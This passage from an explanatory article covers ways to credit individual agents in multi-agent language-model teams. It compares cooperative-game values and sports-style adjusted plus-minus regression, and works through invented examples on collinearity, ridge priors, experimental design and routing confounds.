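| Shapley value | 0.083 | 0.533 | 0.033 |
| Only orders with the coder before the reviewer | 0.117 | 0.467 | 0.067 |
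| Only the order planner, coder, reviewer | 0 | 0.600 | 0.050 |
| Myerson value, if plans reach the coder through the reviewer | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.100 |

The order in which agents work is a poor guide to the order in which they should join the calculation. Excluding orders in which the reviewer joins before there is any code to review seems reasonable, and it doubles the reviewer's credit. But following the workflow exactly leaves only one order, and the planner then gets no credit because a plan earns no points until someone writes the program.

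Selçuk and Suzuki explain that the Myerson value is the Shapley value of a game restricted by who can communicate with whom. If the agents in a partial team aren't all linked, directly or through each other, the team splits into separate groups, and its value is the sum of what those groups achieve alone. In the last row of the table, the planner and coder can't communicate without the reviewer, so together they score only the coder's 0.40. The reviewer therefore gets extra credit for passing on the plan. If the planner sends its plan directly to the coder, the Myerson value is the same as the Shapley value here, because any team without the coder scores zero.

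Adding up the scores of separate groups makes sense when the score is money but less so when it is a pass rate, because two groups that each pass 60% of the same tasks can't pass 120% between them.

The Owen value is for teams with natural groups. It averages only over orders in which each group's members join one after another. This solves the duplicate reviewer problem. If the two reviewers form a group, together they get the 0.033 that the single reviewer had, and the planner and coder keep their original credits. Grouping would also stop the search agent's owner from gaining by copying it. But someone has to know which agents are copies, which is difficult if an owner is hiding it.

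Lu and colleagues put the workers in one group and the orchestrator in another. If neither side can score without the other, the Owen value splits the credit equally between the orchestrator and the workers as a group, however many workers there are. The choice among these variants mattered little for deciding which agents to change. When Lu and colleagues changed agents in the order of their Owen or Myerson values, average success differed by only about 0.001 from the result under the Shapley ordering.

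A more basic difficulty is that the same set of agents can perform differently when messages are routed differently. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* points out that v(S) is then not fully defined. The paper's alternative method traces the parts of an answer back through a single run and divides credit equally among agents whose work was jointly needed. If one agent finds the evidence, a second rewrites it, and a third answers directly from the original, the first and third each get half. In a three-agent medical workflow where ordinary Shapley values were well defined, this method used 85.7% fewer model calls than the full Shapley calculation, and the two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.814.

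### Fair shares and practical decisions

The argument for the Shapley value is that each of its axioms is hard to reject on its own. Few people would defend giving credit to an idle agent, or giving two equally useful agents different amounts. Yang and colleagues add that an agent that makes the team worse can receive negative credit, which reduces its reward.

Additivity is the least obvious of the axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that it suits systems whose parts have separate effects, and that Shapley values are not very informative when the parts interact strongly. For instance, if every member of a team is essential, everyone gets the same share, whatever they did. The same formula can be derived without additivity, from efficiency, symmetry and the requirement that an agent's credit depend only on what that agent adds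 to each partial team.

That condition has its own drawback, since it excludes everything else about how the team worked. *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) identifies a similar assumption in Shapley's original paper, that only the value of each partial team matters and not how the team produced it. An agent that achieved a pass through careful work would get the same credit as one that achieved it through a risky shortcut.

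People don't always divide rewards this way either. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) cites a behavioural study in which players violated the null-player and additivity axioms. It also describes a rival standard, the core, which is the set of divisions under which no group could earn more by working alone. The Shapley division of the software team's score is in the core. No division between the two search agents is, because each could earn 0.60 alone and they have only 0.60 to share. The core matters mainly when agents have different owners who could withdraw them, since an agent inside one company's system can't leave to form its own team.

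For an engineer, the more serious objection is that the Shapley value averages over teams nobody would deploy. In three of the six orders, the reviewer joins before the coder and gets zero credit. Those zeros are irrelevant to whether the reviewer should stay in the full team.

*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes subtracting each agent's running cost from the team's value before calculating Shapley values. Suppose running the reviewer costs the equivalent of 0.04 in pass rate. Its net Shapley value is then 0.033 − 0.04, or about −0.007. Dropping the reviewer because of this negative value would be a mistake, since the pass rate would fall by 0.05 and the team would save only the equivalent of 0.04. Leave-one-out gives the right answer here because it measures that 0.05 drop directly.

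Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that dividing a fixed reward is also a practical problem, and that leave-one-out can't solve it. Scaling the leave-one-out credits down from 0.85 to 0.65 would work for the original team, but if the team had two identical reviewers, both would still get zero credit. Shapley himself addressed a different question, about a player's prospects. *Introduction to the Shapley value* (2009) describes his 1953 paper as an attempt to put a number on the value of playing a game. Averaging over many possible teams makes more sense for an agent whose future teammates are unknown.

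The reply works for sharing out a reward, but it doesn't make the Shapley value a good guide to which agent to remove. Even for rewards, the average can be limited to teams that include an essential agent, as Lu and colleagues did in one analysis. If the coder is always present, the planner gets 0.175 and the reviewer 0.075. These shares add up to 0.25, the full team's improvement over the coder working alone. The coder's own 0.40 is not divided.

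The weights can also come from how often each partial team occurs in practice. If the reviewer is randomly unavailable in 10% of runs, the planner adds 0.20 in those runs and 0.15 in the rest, an average of 0.155. This average is the expected loss from removing the planner from this system, and it gives no weight to teams without a coder.

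## Estimating individual effects from the records of many teams

It isn't always possible to run partial teams on purpose, because the team may be a live service, or the runs may be over and the models retired. But the logs often contain many different line-ups, because an orchestrator called a search agent for some tasks and not others, or because a reviewer was unavailable for a week. Basketball analysts work with the same kind of data, since the record of a game shows the score at every change of line-up.

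### Raw plus-minus

If a team scores 60 points and concedes 52 while a player is on court, the player's plus-minus is +8. Any teammate who was on court for the same minutes also gets +8.

This method favors players with strong teammates. *Lecture 4*, a course page on player ratings, calculates plus-minus for the NBA's 2024–25 season. Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, the league's Most Valuable Player, came first with +888. Three of his teammates were also in the top ten, including Luguentz Dort, who came second with +561, and Isaiah Joe, who came third and was mostly a substitute. Few people would rank Dort and Joe as the second- and third-best players in the league.

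Comparing a team's results with and without a player doesn't isolate that player's effect. Rosenbaum (2004) points out in *Measuring How NBA Players Help Their Teams Win* that this comparison measures the player against whoever comes on as a substitute. A weak starter alongside four excellent ones will look good, because the starters tend to leave the court together.

### Holding the other players fixed

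Rosenbaum's correction, adjusted plus-minus, is a regression with one row for each stretch of play between substitutions:

margin = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_K x_K + error.

The margin is the home team's points minus the away team's, per 100 possessions. Each player's x is +1 if they are on court for the home team, −1 if they are on court for the away team, and 0 otherwise. The constant b₀ is the home advantage. The regression finds the b's that bring the predicted margins as close as possible to the actual margins across all the rows. The difference between two players' b's is the expected change in margin if one replaced the other and the other nine players on court stayed the same.

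Only such differences are meaningful here. Every row has five players at +1 and five at −1, so adding the same number to everyone's b changes no prediction. *Lecture 4* therefore treats all players with less than 250 minutes as a single baseline player and compares everyone else with that baseline. A b on its own would describe what happens when a team takes a player off and continues with four, which coaches don't do. An engineer can remove an AI agent without replacing it, as long as the smaller team still runs.

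Rosenbaum used two seasons, 2002–03 and 2003–04, with more than 60,000 rows each. He counted the later season twice as heavily and gave extra weight to close finishes. Kevin Garnett ranked first, at 19.3 points per 100 possessions better than the average player. Most of the others in the top ten were stars, but the top 20 also included several little-used players. Six of the surprising names had standard errors of 4.3 to 6.3 points, so luck could explain most of their high ratings.

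Even with a smaller standard error, a player's rank can remain uncertain. In *Adjusted Plus-Minus*, Ilardi (2007) ranked Rajon Rondo, then a rookie, 16th, with an effect of 5.59 points and a standard error of 3.12. Ilardi estimated about a 96% chance that Rondo was better than average, but also about a 40% chance that he didn't belong in the top 20.

In *Lecture 4*, the regression reduced Dort's rating to 1.9 points and Joe's to 4.1, which is more believable than their earlier ranks of second and third. But Gilgeous-Alexander, at 10.3, dropped out of the top ten, and the new leaders were Tobias Harris, Mouhamed Gueye and Devin Carter. The correction removed the bias from good teammates but added a lot of noise. Terner and Franks (2020), in *Modeling Player and Team Performance in Basketball*, trace the noise to groups of players who usually share the court, because the data contain little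 information about each of them separately. Analysts now usually reduce this noise with ridge regression, which pulls the estimates towards zero.

Rosenbaum used ordinary game statistics instead. He ran a second regression to see how points, rebounds, steals, turnovers and other statistics related to adjusted plus-minus, and used it to predict a rating for each player. These predicted ratings were much less noisy. He then blended the two:

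overall rating = a × adjusted plus-minus + (1 − a) × predicted rating.

For each player, Rosenbaum chose the a between 10% and 90% that gave the smallest standard error. The ratings of little-used players therefore depend mostly on their statistics. He saw Brian Cardinal as the only real outlier in the blended top 20. However, the standard errors depend partly on the assumption that game statistics miss 15% of what players truly contribute.

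The same blend could work for agents, using statistics from the trace such as the share of a reviewer's comments that led to a fix. It would help most for agents that have appeared in only a few runs.

### One row per run

For AI agents, each row is a run. There is usually no opposing team, so an agent's x is 1 if it took part and 0 if it didn't. If every run has exactly one coder, chosen from several models, one of those models has to be the baseline, for the same reason as in basketball.

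The task takes the place of the opponent. If several line-ups have tried the same task, the regression can include a separate term for that task. Otherwise it needs a measure of difficulty that the team couldn't influence, such as how often a standard agent passes the task. The number of messages in the run is a bad measure because a good planner may shorten the run. Even a good measure won't remove all the bias if the orchestrator chose the line-up for reasons that aren't in the log.

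Suppose the software team has two optional agents, A and B, and the log contains 120 runs on similar tasks. The numbers are invented, and the pass rates are long-run averages, since exactly 45% of ten runs can't pass.

| Optional agents | Runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 40% |
| A only | 10 | 55% |
| B only | 10 | 45% |
| A and B | 80 | 60% |

The 90 runs with B have an average pass rate of 58.3%, and the 30 runs without B average 45%, so B appears to add 13.3 percentage points. But A took part in 89% of the runs with B and only 33% of the runs without B. A raises the pass rate by 15 points, so its more frequent presence in the runs with B accounts for 15 × 0.556 = 8.3 points of B's apparent effect.

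The regression gives

pass rate = 40 + 15x_A + 5x_B,

which matches all four rows of the table. B adds 5 points without A (45 against 40) and 5 points with A (60 against 55).

With only 120 runs, the standard error of B's effect would be about 12.5 points, so an engineer with this log couldn't tell whether B was useful. Reducing the error to 2.5 points would take about 3,000 runs in the same proportions. Spreading the same 120 runs evenly over the four line-ups would reduce the error to about 9 points, because 80 runs of the same line-up add little to the comparison.

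Rosenbaum got about 50 rows of data from each of the 1,189 basketball games in the 2003–04 season, but a multi-agent run in which the team stays the same gives only one.

For pass-or-fail results, a logistic regression is usually better than adding percentage points:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = c + b_A x_A + b_B x_B − difficulty,

where p is the probability of a pass and the left side is its log-odds. This is a small departure from sports practice. Macdonald, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Using Regression Adjusted Plus-Minus to Quantify Player Effect in Team Sports*, note that most adjusted plus-minus models are generalized linear models, a family that includes both ordinary and logistic regression.

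In the example, A adds 0.61 to the log-odds and B adds 0.20, and these effects also match the table exactly. The two versions give different predictions for easier and harder tasks. If the team passes a task 95% of the time without A and B, adding percentage points predicts a pass rate of 115% with both, while the logistic version predicts 98%. If the team passes only 5% of the time without them, adding percentage points predicts 25% and the logistic version predicts 11%.

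### The nearest use on AI logs

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published adjusted plus-minus for the logs of teams of language models. The closest work is by Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, who studied coding agents that each use a single model. They separated the effect of the model from that of its scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and other software around it:

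P(pass) = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty),

where σ converts log-odds into a probability. This is the logistic regression above, with a model and a scaffold in place of A and B.

Ge and colleagues tested the regression on combinations of model and scaffold that were missing from the data, although each model and scaffold had appeared in other combinations. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The regression scored 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Predicting from each task's average pass rate alone scored 0.852 and 0.839. A version that had seen all the results scored 0.949 and 0.935, so any special match between model and scaffold could explain little more.

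The result is encouraging for simple additive models, but it concerns language models paired with scaffolds rather than agents working as teammates. Ge and colleagues excluded agents that used several language models. They suggest giving each such group of models one joint ability, which would rate the group without dividing credit among its members. They also warn that estimating separate effects for models and scaffolds may stop working as companies train more models together with specialized scaffolds.

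### When effects don't add up

Additive models fit poorly when one agent's failure makes the whole pipeline fail. Suppose a search agent finds the right document half the time, and a writer turns a right document into a correct answer half the time. The team passes 25% of its tasks. A search agent that succeeds 80% of the time raises the pass rate to 40%, and an equally improved writer does the same. Using both gives 64%, but an additive model predicts only 55%, because it adds two gains of 15 points. Logistic regression predicts 57%. A regression on the logarithm of the pass rate would predict 64% exactly, because each improvement multiplies the pass rate by 1.6.

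The better writer therefore adds 15 points with the old search agent and 24 with the new one. An additive regression gives a single number between the two, and that number depends on how often each search agent appears in the log. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) argues that no single number per agent can account for interaction, and defines a separate contribution for each set of agents already present.

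Agents can also be worth less together, like the software team's two identical reviewers: either one adds 5 points, but the second adds nothing.

The usual remedy is an interaction term, an extra column that is 1 only when both agents take part:

pass rate = c + b_A x_A + b_B x_B + b_AB x_A x_B.

b_AB is −5 points for the two reviewers and +9 for the better search agent and writer. Ilardi proposed such terms for basketball, to test the belief that Damon Jones played well mainly alongside Shaquille O'Neal, who drew defenders away from Jones. Ilardi described the work as slow and had no results to report yet.

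Estimating interactions takes far more data than estimating individual effects. In the 120-run example, the standard error of the interaction between A and B would be about 25 points. A system with 20 agents has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible trios, many of which may never appear in the log. It is safer to include only the few interactions that the team's design gives some reason to expect, such as one between two reviewers with similar instructions.

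### Rating pairs and larger groups

In *Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus*, Josephs and Upton (2024) tried to rate players, pairs and larger groups together. They began with an invented game in which five players appear three at a time.

| Line-up | Minutes | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | +3 |
| A, B, D | 3 | +2 |
| C, D, E | 2 | −1 |
| B, D, E | 1 | −2 |
| A, B, E | 1 | 0 |

A never played without B. Ordinary regression gives A 2 points and B none, but this split depends on the single minute B played without A. If B's line-up had lost that minute by one point instead of two, the regression would have given A and B 1 point each.

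Adding a column for every pair puts A and B almost level and makes them the best pair. But Josephs and Upton found that adding columns for larger groups is unworkable, because the columns soon far outnumber the rows. They instead treat the team as a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two points. Each player is a point, and each line-up is a link. They also add links for the smaller groups, which become extra rows in the regression. For example, the pair A and B gets a row with its total of +5 over seven minutes.

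The columns are still individual players, so the predicted score for a pair is the sum of its members' effects. For the 2021–22 Philadelphia 76ers, Joel Embiid's effect was 14.1 and James Harden's was 8.9. The pair's score was 22.9, which differs from their sum only because of rounding. This version can rank pairs, but it can't show that a pair is worth more than the sum of its members' effects.

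A second version gives every player, pair and larger group its own value. It pulls the values of overlapping groups closer together, and the pull is stronger when the groups share more members. Evidence about Embiid with other teammates therefore helps to estimate the value of Embiid with Harden, but the pair's value can still differ from the sum of the two players' values. Embiid and Tyrese Maxey had the best raw plus-minus of any pair, at +268, but ranked tenth by this method. Embiid and Matisse Thybulle had a raw plus-minus of only +82 but ranked fifth, which Josephs and Upton attribute to the pair's defence.

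These rankings are uncertain. Embiid and Harden ranked first, but the 50% interval for their rank ran from second to ninth, which excludes first place. Josephs and Upton had no true values to check against, so they compared their ratings of individual players with other basketball statistics. With AI agents, an engineer can run a promising pair on new tasks and see whether it does better than expected.

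### Skill ratings

Rating systems for games also estimate individual skill from team results, but they update after each game instead of analysing the whole log at once. One of the best known is TrueSkill, which Herbrich and colleagues introduced in 2006. An agent gains more for beating a strong opponent than a weak one, as *LLMArena* (2024) explains.

*MINDGAMES* (2026) used TrueSkill for a competition with 944 submitted agents. Each agent starts with an estimated skill of 25 and an uncertainty of 25/3 (about 8.3). TrueSkill predicts which team will win by adding up the members' estimated skills. The more surprising the result, the more the ratings change.

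Within a team, the most uncertain ratings change the most, in proportion to the square of their uncertainty. If a newcomer with an uncertainty of 8.3 wins alongside an established agent with an uncertainty of 2, the newcomer's rating rises about 17 times as much. This is sensible when little is known about the newcomer, but it doesn't reflect how much each agent contributed to the win. Only results with other teammates can correct a mistake in how credit was divided. Two agents that start with equal ratings and always play together will keep equal ratings, even if one of them does nothing.

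TrueSkill also needs a winner and a loser. A software team has no opponent, but the task can be treated as one, with a difficulty rating that rises when teams fail it.

Ratings can be misleading when games end for reasons other than skill. In Secret Mafia, one of the *MINDGAMES* games, six players try to identify or conceal the mafia members among them. A small group of agents made unusually many invalid moves, and others could gain rating points just by surviving those errors. Ratings based on a log of software runs would have the same problem if one agent often crashed the run, since agents that rarely worked with it would look better than they were.

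*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared several rating methods on 31,472 games of Werewolf, a similar game with eight players. OpenSkill, a system related to TrueSkill, and a version of Elo for groups both ranked the eight models in the same order as a method that scored each role separately, but they were worse at telling the best models apart.

The same study approximates leave-one-out without new runs. For each group of models that had filled a role, such as the four ordinary villagers, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared its average win rate with that of an otherwise identical group in which one model replaced another. They averaged these differences into a substitution index. The paper's formula and its explanation have opposite signs, so anyone reusing the index should check which sign it uses. Replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved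 the results in every role, while GPT-5 mini and two Grok models were generally weak teammates. The benefit of substituting Claude Sonnet 4.5 depended on the role and the model it replaced.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried to rank all 28 pairs of models, but the result was inconclusive, with several ties, including one among the top three. They suggest that missing data may be partly responsible, since 368 of the 756 possible entries in their table of comparisons were empty. But 336 of those were empty because their method doesn't compare two pairs that share a model, and only 32 were empty for lack of games. Many of the pairs may therefore have been too similar to tell apart, even with more than 31,000 games.

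## Agents that always work together

Regression can separate two agents' contributions only if they sometimes appear without each other. In hockey, the twins Henrik and Daniel Sedin were almost always on the ice together for the Vancouver Canucks. *Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression* (Macdonald, 2012) uses them to explain why ratings of individual players have such large errors. Very few results involve only one twin, and only those results help to show which twin contributed more.

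This problem is called collinearity. In the extreme case, agents A and B never appear apart, so x_A and x_B are equal in every row and the regression becomes

pass rate = c + (b_A + b_B)x.

When two agents always work together, an analyst can estimate their combined effect but not each agent's share, however many runs the log contains. If the combined effect is 10 points, individual effects of 10 and 0 fit the log exactly as well as 5 and 5, or 30 and −20. Similarly, if an agent takes part in every run, as an orchestrator often does, its effect can't be separated from the rest of the constant c.

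### The loss of precision

Most pairs do appear apart now and then. If r is the correlation between x_A and x_B, the variance of each estimated effect is larger than it would be for two unrelated agents by the variance inflation factor,

VIF = 1 / (1 − r²).

The standard error grows in proportion to the square root of this factor. A correlation of 0.95 multiplies the standard error by 3.2, and a correlation of 0.99 multiplies it by 7.1.

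Suppose A and B each take part in half of 1,000 runs, and the team passes about half its tasks.

| Correlation | Runs with only one of the two | Standard error of A's effect | Standard error of the combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 3.2 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.95 | 25 | 10.1 points | 3.2 points |
| 0.99 | 5 | 22.4 points | 3.2 points |

The estimate of the pair's combined effect stays precise because the errors in the two individual estimates offset each other. If the estimate for A is 20 points too high, the estimate for B is probably about 20 points too low. When two agents are this hard to separate, publishing one credit for the pair is safer.

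Correlations between pairs of agents don't always reveal the problem. Suppose coder X works on a third of the runs, coder Y works on another third, and a reviewer takes part whenever either of them does. The reviewer's correlation with each coder is only 0.5, but the reviewer's x always equals the sum of the coders' x's, so the regression can't separate the three agents' effects. With more than two agents, r² in the formula becomes the R² from predicting one agent's presence from all the others', which is 1 here.

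### Ridge regression

Ridge regression adds a penalty for large effects to the squared prediction errors and minimises the total,

Σ (actual − predicted)² + λ Σ b_j²,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, the result is the same as in ordinary regression.

Suppose A is worth 10 points, B is worth nothing, and they appear together in 100 runs. Other runs have already established how the team does without them. Leaving luck aside, a penalty of 20 means minimising

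100(10 − b_A − b_B)² + 20(b_A² + b_B²),

which gives b_A = b_B = 1000/220 = 4.55. The total of 9.1 is close to the true 10, but A gets less than half of what it deserves and B gets 4.55 points for nothing. More data wouldn't correct this. With 10,000 runs, each agent would get 4.995. The equal split comes from the penalty, which favours 5 and 5 (5² + 5² = 50) over 10 and 0 (10² + 0² = 100).

Kharrat, López Peña and McHale (2017), in *Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer*, defend the equal split. Two central defenders may play together for nearly every minute of a season, and Kharrat and colleagues consider it intuitively correct to give them identical ratings. They also note that the lasso, a related method, tends to pick one of the two and ignore the other. Equal ratings are a reasonable guess when nothing distinguishes the players, but not evidence that they contributed equally. A club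 that relied on these ratings when selling one of the defenders could lose all of the pair's value or none of it.

Ridge regression is more useful when the participants are sometimes apart. Macdonald applied it to the National Hockey League seasons from 2007–08 to 2010–11 and compared the results with ordinary regression. Pavel Datsyuk spent 90% of his power-play time (when the opposing team is short of players) with his teammate Nicklas Lidstrom. Ordinary regression gave Datsyuk a negative rating for power-play offence and Lidstrom a rating of about 4 goals per 60 minutes. Ridge regression gave them 0.77 and 1.37, which is much more believable for two of the league's best players.

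Ridge ratings for offence were also more consistent from season to season, but the goal-based ridge ratings for short-handed defence were not. Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because two players who stay together can get the same wrong split of credit every year.

Analysts often choose λ by cross-validation, fitting the model to part of the data and keeping the λ that best predicts the rest. Macdonald approximated this, and also made λ large enough to bring the variance inflation factors below 10. But good predictions don't confirm the split between A and B, because if the two always appear together, effects of 10 and 0 give the same prediction for every run as effects of 5 and 5.

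### Priors from other evidence

Ridge regression is equivalent to starting with a prior belief that every effect is probably near zero. Jacobs (2026), in *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era*, gives the relation:

λ = noise variance / prior variance.

For a team that passes about half its tasks, the noise in a single run has a standard deviation of 50 points. A penalty of 20 then implies a prior standard deviation of about 11 points for each agent's effect. With this prior, the estimate for A is still 4.55, but its 95% interval runs from about −12 to 21. If the 100 runs were repeated many times, the estimate would typically vary by only 2.3 points. The wide interval is the better guide because it includes the uncertainty about how to divide the credit.

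If other evidence suggests an effect of m_j for each agent, the prior can be centred on m_j instead of zero, and the penalty becomes λ Σ (b_j − m_j)². Suppose tests of each agent working alone suggest 6 points for A and 0 for B. The estimates are then 7.8 and 1.8. The 100 runs raise both by the same amount, because the prior total of 6 was too low, but the 6-point gap between the agents comes entirely from the tests. Anyone who publishes such estimates should say where the prior came from.

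Jacobs watched video of 2,179 basketball games from 1984 to 1996 to reconstruct which players were on court. Kevin Garnett appears in only 17 of the games, and Jacobs warns that the rating of such a player depends mostly on the prior. The prior was zero, so a player with few games looks average whatever their ability. Jacobs suggests using game statistics to build a more informative prior. For an AI agent, the prior could similarly be based on results from solo tests or from other teams.

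The penalty should be as large for a short log as for a long one, because neither variance in the formula for λ depends on the number of runs. Jacobs instead made the penalty proportional to the share of a season's games on video. A full season would have a penalty of 5,000, but 1994–95, with only ten games on video, had one of 45. Jacobs calls the ratings for that season highly unreliable.

### Pooling rarely used agents

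An orchestrator that creates helpers during a run may fill the log with agents that appear only once or twice. Deleting their columns from the regression can distort the other estimates, because it may then assign the helpers' effect to the agents that usually work with them.

In *Dummy RAPM*, Watts, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) studied this problem in basketball. They pooled all players who averaged less than ten minutes per appearance and added columns for how many of those players each team had on court. They then predicted the points margins of March and April games in 16 seasons, using the line-ups that actually played. The typical error was 12.856 points with the added columns and 12.897 points when those players were deleted instead. The added columns gave better predictions in 13 of the 16 seasons.

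The improvement is small, and the improvement over giving every player a column is even smaller, at 0.026 points, which could be chance. The results therefore suggest that pooling simplifies the model without reducing accuracy, as long as the model still counts the pooled players. For AI teams, one column could count the extra search helpers in each run and another the extra reviewers. However, an orchestrator may create more helpers for harder tasks, which would make the helpers look harmful.

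### Using outcomes that occur more often

Another way to reduce the noise is to use an outcome that occurs more often than the final one. A hockey team scores only two to four goals in a typical game but takes about ten shots for every goal. Macdonald therefore repeated the ridge regression with shots, converting the results to goals at the league's average scoring rate. Alex Ovechkin's offensive rating at even strength moved only from 0.46 to 0.45 goals per 60 minutes, but its standard error fell from 0.18 to 0.07.

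The disadvantage of using shots is that they ignore a player's skill at turning a shot into a goal. Sidney Crosby's rating fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when Macdonald switched to shots. Kharrat and colleagues partly address this by valuing each shot at its estimated probability of scoring, based on factors such as its location. They leave the shooter's scoring ability out of this estimate because it would feed information about the player back into the player's own rating.

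For the software team, the share of hidden tests passed is a more detailed outcome than a single pass or fail. Twenty tests of one program give less information than twenty runs, because a bad program tends to fail many tests together. If every pair of test results has a correlation of 0.5, twenty tests carry about as much information as two independent ones. The share can also be misleading, because a coder whose programs always pass 19 of the 20 tests would get a high score even though the team would fail every task.

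More frequent outcomes reduce noise but don't separate agents that are never apart.

### Varying the line-up on purpose

With AI agents, a few planned runs that use A and B separately can improve the estimates of their effects more than a long log of ordinary runs. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, adding 50 runs with only A and 50 with only B would reduce the standard error of A's effect from 22.4 to 5.1 points. Ordinary logging would need about 19,000 runs to reach the same precision. This assumes that the new tasks are similar to the old ones and that each agent has the same effect with or without the other.

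The simplest method is rotation, in which each optional agent sits out in turn, so that all of them miss the same number of runs. But if the reviewer sits out for a whole week and that week's tasks are unusually hard, the reviewer will look better than it is. Rotating within each batch of tasks, in a shuffled order, is safer.

In random substitution, a random draw before each run, rather than a fixed schedule, decides whether a standard stand-in replaces the agent. The draw must not depend on the task, and the orchestrator must not be able to overrule it for hard tasks. The difference in pass rates between runs with the agent and runs with the stand-in then measures the agent's effect relative to the stand-in.

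### How many runs to plan

Suppose the software team passes 65% of its tasks with the reviewer and 60% without. The usual formula for the number of runs needed in each arm, meaning with each line-up, is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Here n is about 1,470, which makes about 2,940 runs in total. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many runs.

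Testing both line-ups on the same tasks can save many runs. Suppose 10% of tasks pass only with the reviewer, 5% pass only without it, and the rest have the same result either way. Then about 460 tasks are enough, or 920 runs in total. The saving is smaller if repeated runs on the same task often give different results.

The operators of a live service might prefer to drop the reviewer from only 10% of runs. The test would then need about 8,300 runs, 830 of them without the reviewer, and would be expected to cause about 42 extra failures, compared with 73 in a test with equal arms. Unequal arms therefore make sense when ordinary runs are happening anyway, but are wasteful when every run is an extra expense.

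### Testing several agents at once

A factorial design varies several agents independently, so each run provides evidence about all of them. Three optional agents can form eight line-ups. If each line-up gets the same number of runs, the presence of one agent is uncorrelated with the presence of another, and in 2,940 runs each agent is present in 1,470 and absent from 1,470. Comparing the full team with three reduced teams, at 1,470 runs each, would take 5,880 runs.

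However, the factorial design measures each agent's Banzhaf value, which can differ from its leave-one-out credit.

*EO-Agents* shows how to use a factorial design when every role must be filled. Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues (2026) built a team that suggests research using NASA datasets. A filter selects promising pairs of datasets, a generator writes a hypothesis about each pair, and a judge scores it. They tried GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in each role, in all eight combinations. The judge's model explained 25.1% of the variation in scores for importance, while the filter's and generator's models together explained 0.34%. As the judge, GPT-5.2 gave scores about 0.6 points higher than Claude did on a five-point scale. If the generator and judge had always changed models together, the generator could have received credit for the judge's leniency.

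Testing every line-up isn't always necessary. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four optional parts of a single agent that writes input files for scientific simulations: document search, a memory sheet, a validator the agent could call, and a compulsory check before it finished. They ran only the eight of 16 combinations that had an even number of parts (none, all four, and the six pairs). Search lowered the average score by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other three parts each changed it by at most 0.011.

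Ho and colleagues chose this half because it keeps each part's effect separate from any interaction between two parts. But it can't separate the interactions from each other. For example, an extra benefit from combining search with memory would look the same as one from combining the validator with the final check. The validator and the final check also run the same test on the file, so each may seem less useful when the other is present.

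How much this matters depends on how strong the interactions are. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) covers all 32 combinations of five optional parts of a question-answering agent. A model that adds the five parts' separate effects explained 87% of the variation in results for combinations left out of the fitting. Adding all ten interactions between pairs reduced this to 75%. The paper concludes that the parts mostly have separate effects. However, the larger model had to estimate 16 numbers from about 32 results, so it could predict badly even if the interactions are real. The evidence therefore supports starting with separate effects more than it rules out interactions.

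### Reassigning people at random

Economists have measured what individual people add to a group by assigning them to groups at random. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, first tested 255 people alone on memory, pattern recognition and finding the maximum of an unknown function. They then randomly assigned these people to 343 groups of three, with each person in up to four groups. They predicted each group's score from its members' individual scores, and rated each person by how far that person's groups beat their predictions on average.

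One random assignment wouldn't have been enough, because a group's good result could come from any of its three members or from how well they happened to work together. If a person's groups keep doing better than predicted with different teammates, that person is more likely to be the cause.

Weidmann and Deming found that, after adjusting for individual skill at the task, being one standard deviation better as a team player raised a group's performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% of the effect of individual skill. Without the adjustment, the figure was 0.24. The unadjusted figure is more relevant to someone choosing a teammate, since a skilled teammate is useful even without any special talent for teamwork.

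Each person worked in only four groups, too few to rate individuals precisely, so the study is better evidence that people differ as team players than of who the best ones are. On a separate code-breaking task, groups with higher average ratings did somewhat better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.185). With AI agents, an experimenter could run the same solo tests and then put copies of each agent in hundreds of random teams.

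In a later experiment that used random assignment, *How do you identify a good manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2026) found that people who chose to be managers performed worse than managers picked at random. Records of teams led only by volunteers could not have shown this difference.

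## Telling an agent from its role and its tasks

Randomly chosen leaders ran some of the teams in that management experiment, but AI systems rarely assign tasks to agents at random. A router, which may be a small program or the orchestrator itself, usually sends each task to the agent predicted to do well for the price. An agent's pass rate therefore depends on the tasks it received as well as on its ability.

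Suppose a router can give a programming task to a coder running on a strong, expensive model S or on a weak, cheap model W. It sends most hard tasks to S and most easy ones to W. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Hard tasks passed | Easy tasks passed | All tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 63 of 90 (70%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |
| W | 5 of 10 (50%) | 72 of 90 (80%) | 77 of 100 (77%) |

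W looks better overall, but S is 20 points better on hard tasks and 10 points better on easy ones. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, comes here from role confounding, which means mistaking the effect of an agent's role or tasks for the effect of the agent. An engineer who trusted the last column might give all the work to W, which would lower the overall pass rate from 74.5% to 65%.

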